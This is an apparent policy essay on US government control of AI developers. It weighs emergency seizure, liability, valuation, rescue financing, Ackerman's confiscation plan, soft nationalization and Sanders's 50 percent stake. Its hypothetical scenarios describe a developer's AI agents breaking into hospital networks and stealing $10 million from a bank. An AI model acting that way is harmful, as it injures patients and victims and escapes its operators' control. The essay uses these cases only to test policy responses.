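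She then halts the training run. Legally this is her decision, but only about twenty engineers have the passwords. If they refuse, the cloud company can cut off the chips, so the government needs an order covering that company too. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, the 100,000 training chips cost $6 million a day whether or not they are working. The engineers save the model's progress every two hours, so a mistaken halt would waste at most $500,000 of completed work, plus the rent for the idle time. That is a small loss compared with another attack on hospitals, so she should stop the run before investigating.

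Within a week the administrator has to meet payroll and pay both cloud companies. If the company's revenue doesn't cover this, she needs money from Congress. Four senior safety researchers resign. The London office's directors ask their lawyers whether British law lets them follow her instructions. An Irish judge orders the data center to preserve its copy of the weights as evidence, and the developer's owners ask an American court to suspend the seizure.

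By the sixtieth day, investigators have found the fault that let the agents into the hospitals. Congress declines to extend the seizure, so the administrator returns the company. The owners get their offices and computers back. But unlike a railroad, a model can be copied, so the government still has the weights unless the law requires it to delete them. A year after the order, competitors have overtaken the company's best model, several more researchers have left, and the owners are suing for the damage.

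When a government takes over an AI developer, responsibility for harm can be hard to divide. Suppose the company releases an agent at 9 a.m., a government administrator takes control at noon, and the agent breaks into a bank at 3 p.m. and steals $10 million. The administrator could have disconnected the agent by 12:30. A fair law would hold the company liable for the unsafe release and the government liable for failing to stop the agent once the administrator had a reasonable chance, and would let a court divide the $10 million between them.

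Current law would make the government's share of any damages difficult to collect. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence but excludes many discretionary decisions, and choosing which services to leave running might well be one. The law authorizing the seizure should therefore make the government liable for such decisions. Otherwise, both parties will deny liability, the company because it followed orders and the government because the decision was discretionary.

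### What control would cost

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. After AI shares fell, it closed the first part of the round in November at $1.25 trillion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Its valuation in March had been $852 billion, so a law passed in November that set the price at the March valuation would have saved taxpayers $398 billion. But recent investors would have had the same complaint as the Italian trader who bought a monitor just before the state took it.

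Even the lower November figure is nearly seven times the peak government commitment to AIG. The whole company may be worth a different amount, because the new investors are buying less than 2 percent of it. Borrowing $1.25 trillion at 4 percent would cost the government $50 billion a year in interest, and OpenAI has no profits to cover it. The company had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Interfax-Ukraine reports. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. A government that owned all the shares would have to replace that pay with cash or expect more employees to leave.

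Temporary use should cost less, but there is no market price because nobody rents out AI developers. Suppose the government holds OpenAI for three months and its decisions raise the company's operating loss from $10.9 billion to $13 billion. The earlier cases suggest very different payments.

| Basis of payment | Amount for three months |
|---|---|
| Average past operating income, as for the railroads in 1918 | Nothing, if the company lost money throughout the base years |
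| Extra losses that the government caused, as Justice Reed proposed | $2.1 billion |
| All losses during possession, as Justice Black proposed | $13 billion |
| A return of 10 percent a year on $1.25 trillion | $31.25 billion |

The railroad formula would give investors nothing for a company they value for its future profits. Reed's rule seems fairer than Black's here, as it did for Pewee's mine, but it doesn't cover lasting damage. If OpenAI were worth $250 billion less when the government returned it, the owners could cite the wartime laundry case, in which the government had to pay for lost customers. They would still have to prove how much of the fall the seizure caused.

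A rescue would be much cheaper. If the market collapsed and OpenAI couldn't pay its cloud suppliers, the government could put in $60 billion in return for new shares amounting to 80 percent of the company. The $60 billion is less than a twentieth of the price of buying OpenAI outright in November, and would last about 16 months if the company's cash needs matched its operating losses at the third-quarter rate. If OpenAI were later worth $300 billion, the government's shares would be worth $240 billion and the old shareholders' $60 billion. If it failed, taxpayers could lose everything they put in. The cloud companies might well be paid in full either way, as AIG's banks were.

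If the shares were valued as though the government had given no aid, the old shareholders would probably have no grounds for complaint, unless the government had caused the collapse. In jhallard's scenario, public threats and compulsory orders frighten away investors, the developer can no longer pay for its computers, and the government then rescues it in return for board seats. If the government doesn't have to pay for value it created, it also shouldn't pay less because its own threats made the developer less valuable.

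### Outright nationalization and gradual control

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the developers without paying. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, 2025), he argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires, and only the state has enough power to control them. He expected a market collapse to give the government its chance. The government could use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory" and put failing companies into receivership. After some readers took a later column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

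The argument about importance is strong, and some of the industry's leaders have said similar things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The legal plan is much weaker. Ackerman suggests restoring the act's lapsed requisition power, but the Fifth Amendment would still require payment. His proposed timing makes more sense, because an insolvent developer's shares might be worth nothing.

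Gradual control, or "soft nationalization", avoids the purchase price. The government leaves the company with its owners but gains more say over what it does. The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages:

1. Officials gain information through reports and tests.
2. They gain a say over training runs, releases and who may use the riskiest capabilities.
3. Developers build models for classified work, in secure facilities, and give the government priority in a crisis.
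4. The government considers a takeover only if these measures fail or a crisis overtakes them.

The first stage is well under way. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for giving the government access to certain models 30 days before release. That September, developers agreed in a White House accord to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Townhall proposes a second accord under which developers would use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve users. It cites an estimate that they now use less than 40 percent for this, and suggests the same evaluators could check compliance.

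The best argument for this approach is that it gives the government a say over releases without driving away the researchers. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it matters most, and informal pressure is hard to challenge in court. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House as improvising the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. It also warns that unpredictable American controls make Chinese open models, which anyone can download, more attractive abroad.

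### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for a more direct claim on the largest AI companies, a one-time 50 percent tax that they would pay in stock. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. He argues that developers built their models from humanity's books, code and conversations, so the public should share the wealth. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that he compares his proposed fund to Norway's oil fund and Alaska's, which pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

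Half of OpenAI at the November valuation would be worth $625 billion, or about $1,800 for each American. That is roughly one year's payment in Alaska, and the fund could pay it only once, by selling all the shares. A larger benefit would depend on the other developers' shares and on profits that OpenAI does not yet make. Equal board seats would not give the government control either, because neither side could outvote the other. In the noon crisis, a divided board might not reach a decision about the training run by evening.

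Bernie Sanders's plan to take half-ownership of large AI companies through a tax paid in shares would face a serious constitutional challenge. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, he took the idea from two law professors who proposed such a tax but left the rate for the political process to decide. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, says the plan would violate the Takings Clause. Sanders can reply that Congress has broad power to tax and that taxes are not ordinarily takings. But a tax that takes half the votes in a handful of companies looks much more like singling out particular owners than an ordinary corporate tax does. A smaller, non-voting stake in a broader group of companies would be easier to defend.

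President Trump has shown interest in a voluntary version. In June, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, he described government stakes as almost "a partnership with the American public". Dolan also cites a report that officials had discussed developers giving up shares. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* says that in July Altman reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and suggested that other developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund. At the November valuation, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American.

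OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share in the growth AI produces. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) makes the best case for small stakes, arguing that developers need public support and could earn it by giving the public a non-voting share of the gains. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. As with Intel, a government that profits from an AI developer has a reason to regulate it less strictly.

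A 5 percent stake would do little for safety. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* lists, among current proposals, a golden share with a veto when public safety is at risk. That would be better for safety, because officials could use the veto to stop a release and would not get a share of the profits from allowing it.

By December 2026 the administration had acquired or announced stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, and Trump was reportedly considering one in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In November the Cato Institute counted 22 of the 41 deals as still only announcements. Its *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* adds that the Senate defense bill would let the Pentagon buy shares until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, which would exclude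 OpenAI. Sanders's plan will have a friendlier Congress when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump could veto a compulsory 50 percent stake even if he likes voluntary ones.

### The case against state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both nationalization and partial government stakes in AI companies. He argues that nobody knows which ideas will work, so competing companies have to find out by trying them. A government with a stake would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would probably protect its own investments from competitors. He also sees a danger to free speech. He would rather share the wealth through broad taxes and address risks through general regulations.

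jhallard's account of how developers work supports much of this. The scenario ends with the government in control of a company that has lost its best researchers and its lead, while the most advanced work continues elsewhere. This is a thought experiment by someone whose profession values independence, and it assumes an uncooperative company. But the Army had trouble enough at S. A. Woods, where the machines and the product were well understood.

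Thierer's argument is strongest against permanent ownership. When one company's agents are inside hospital networks, competition does not help an official decide what to do that day, and a general regulation helps only if it is already written and can be enforced immediately. A government can halt a training run for two months without deciding how the industry's technology should develop, though it may find the power useful enough to keep.

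### Power in the executive or in a company

A President who controlled an advanced AI developer could become much more powerful at home. Presidents have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, leak or resign. If models could do much of the work of analysts, investigators and hackers, a President with enough computers would need fewer willing people. The researchers' freedom to quit makes a developer hard to run, and it also limits what a government can do with one.

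Private control also concentrates power. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, argues that leaving AI to companies puts military and intelligence matters beyond democratic oversight. Voters can remove a President but not a chief executive, and a founder who controls enough shareholder votes may be able to ignore the other shareholders. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty.

The reply is fair, but the two dangers are not equal. A company can't arrest its critics or command an army, and it has competitors, even if only three or four. A President who already has those powers gains more from controlling a model than a company does, especially if Congress and the courts can't see how he uses it. But private ownership would not make a company safe if its model could overpower other institutions.

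A law can let the government stop a model without letting it use one. In the noon example, the law could let the administrator halt training and disconnect agents on her own authority, but forbid any federal agency to use the seized model without a separate vote of Congress. It could also require a court to check that officials had deleted their copies when the 60 days ended. Jackson wanted someone other than the executive to control emergency powers, and the use of the copy is the power that most needs that control here.
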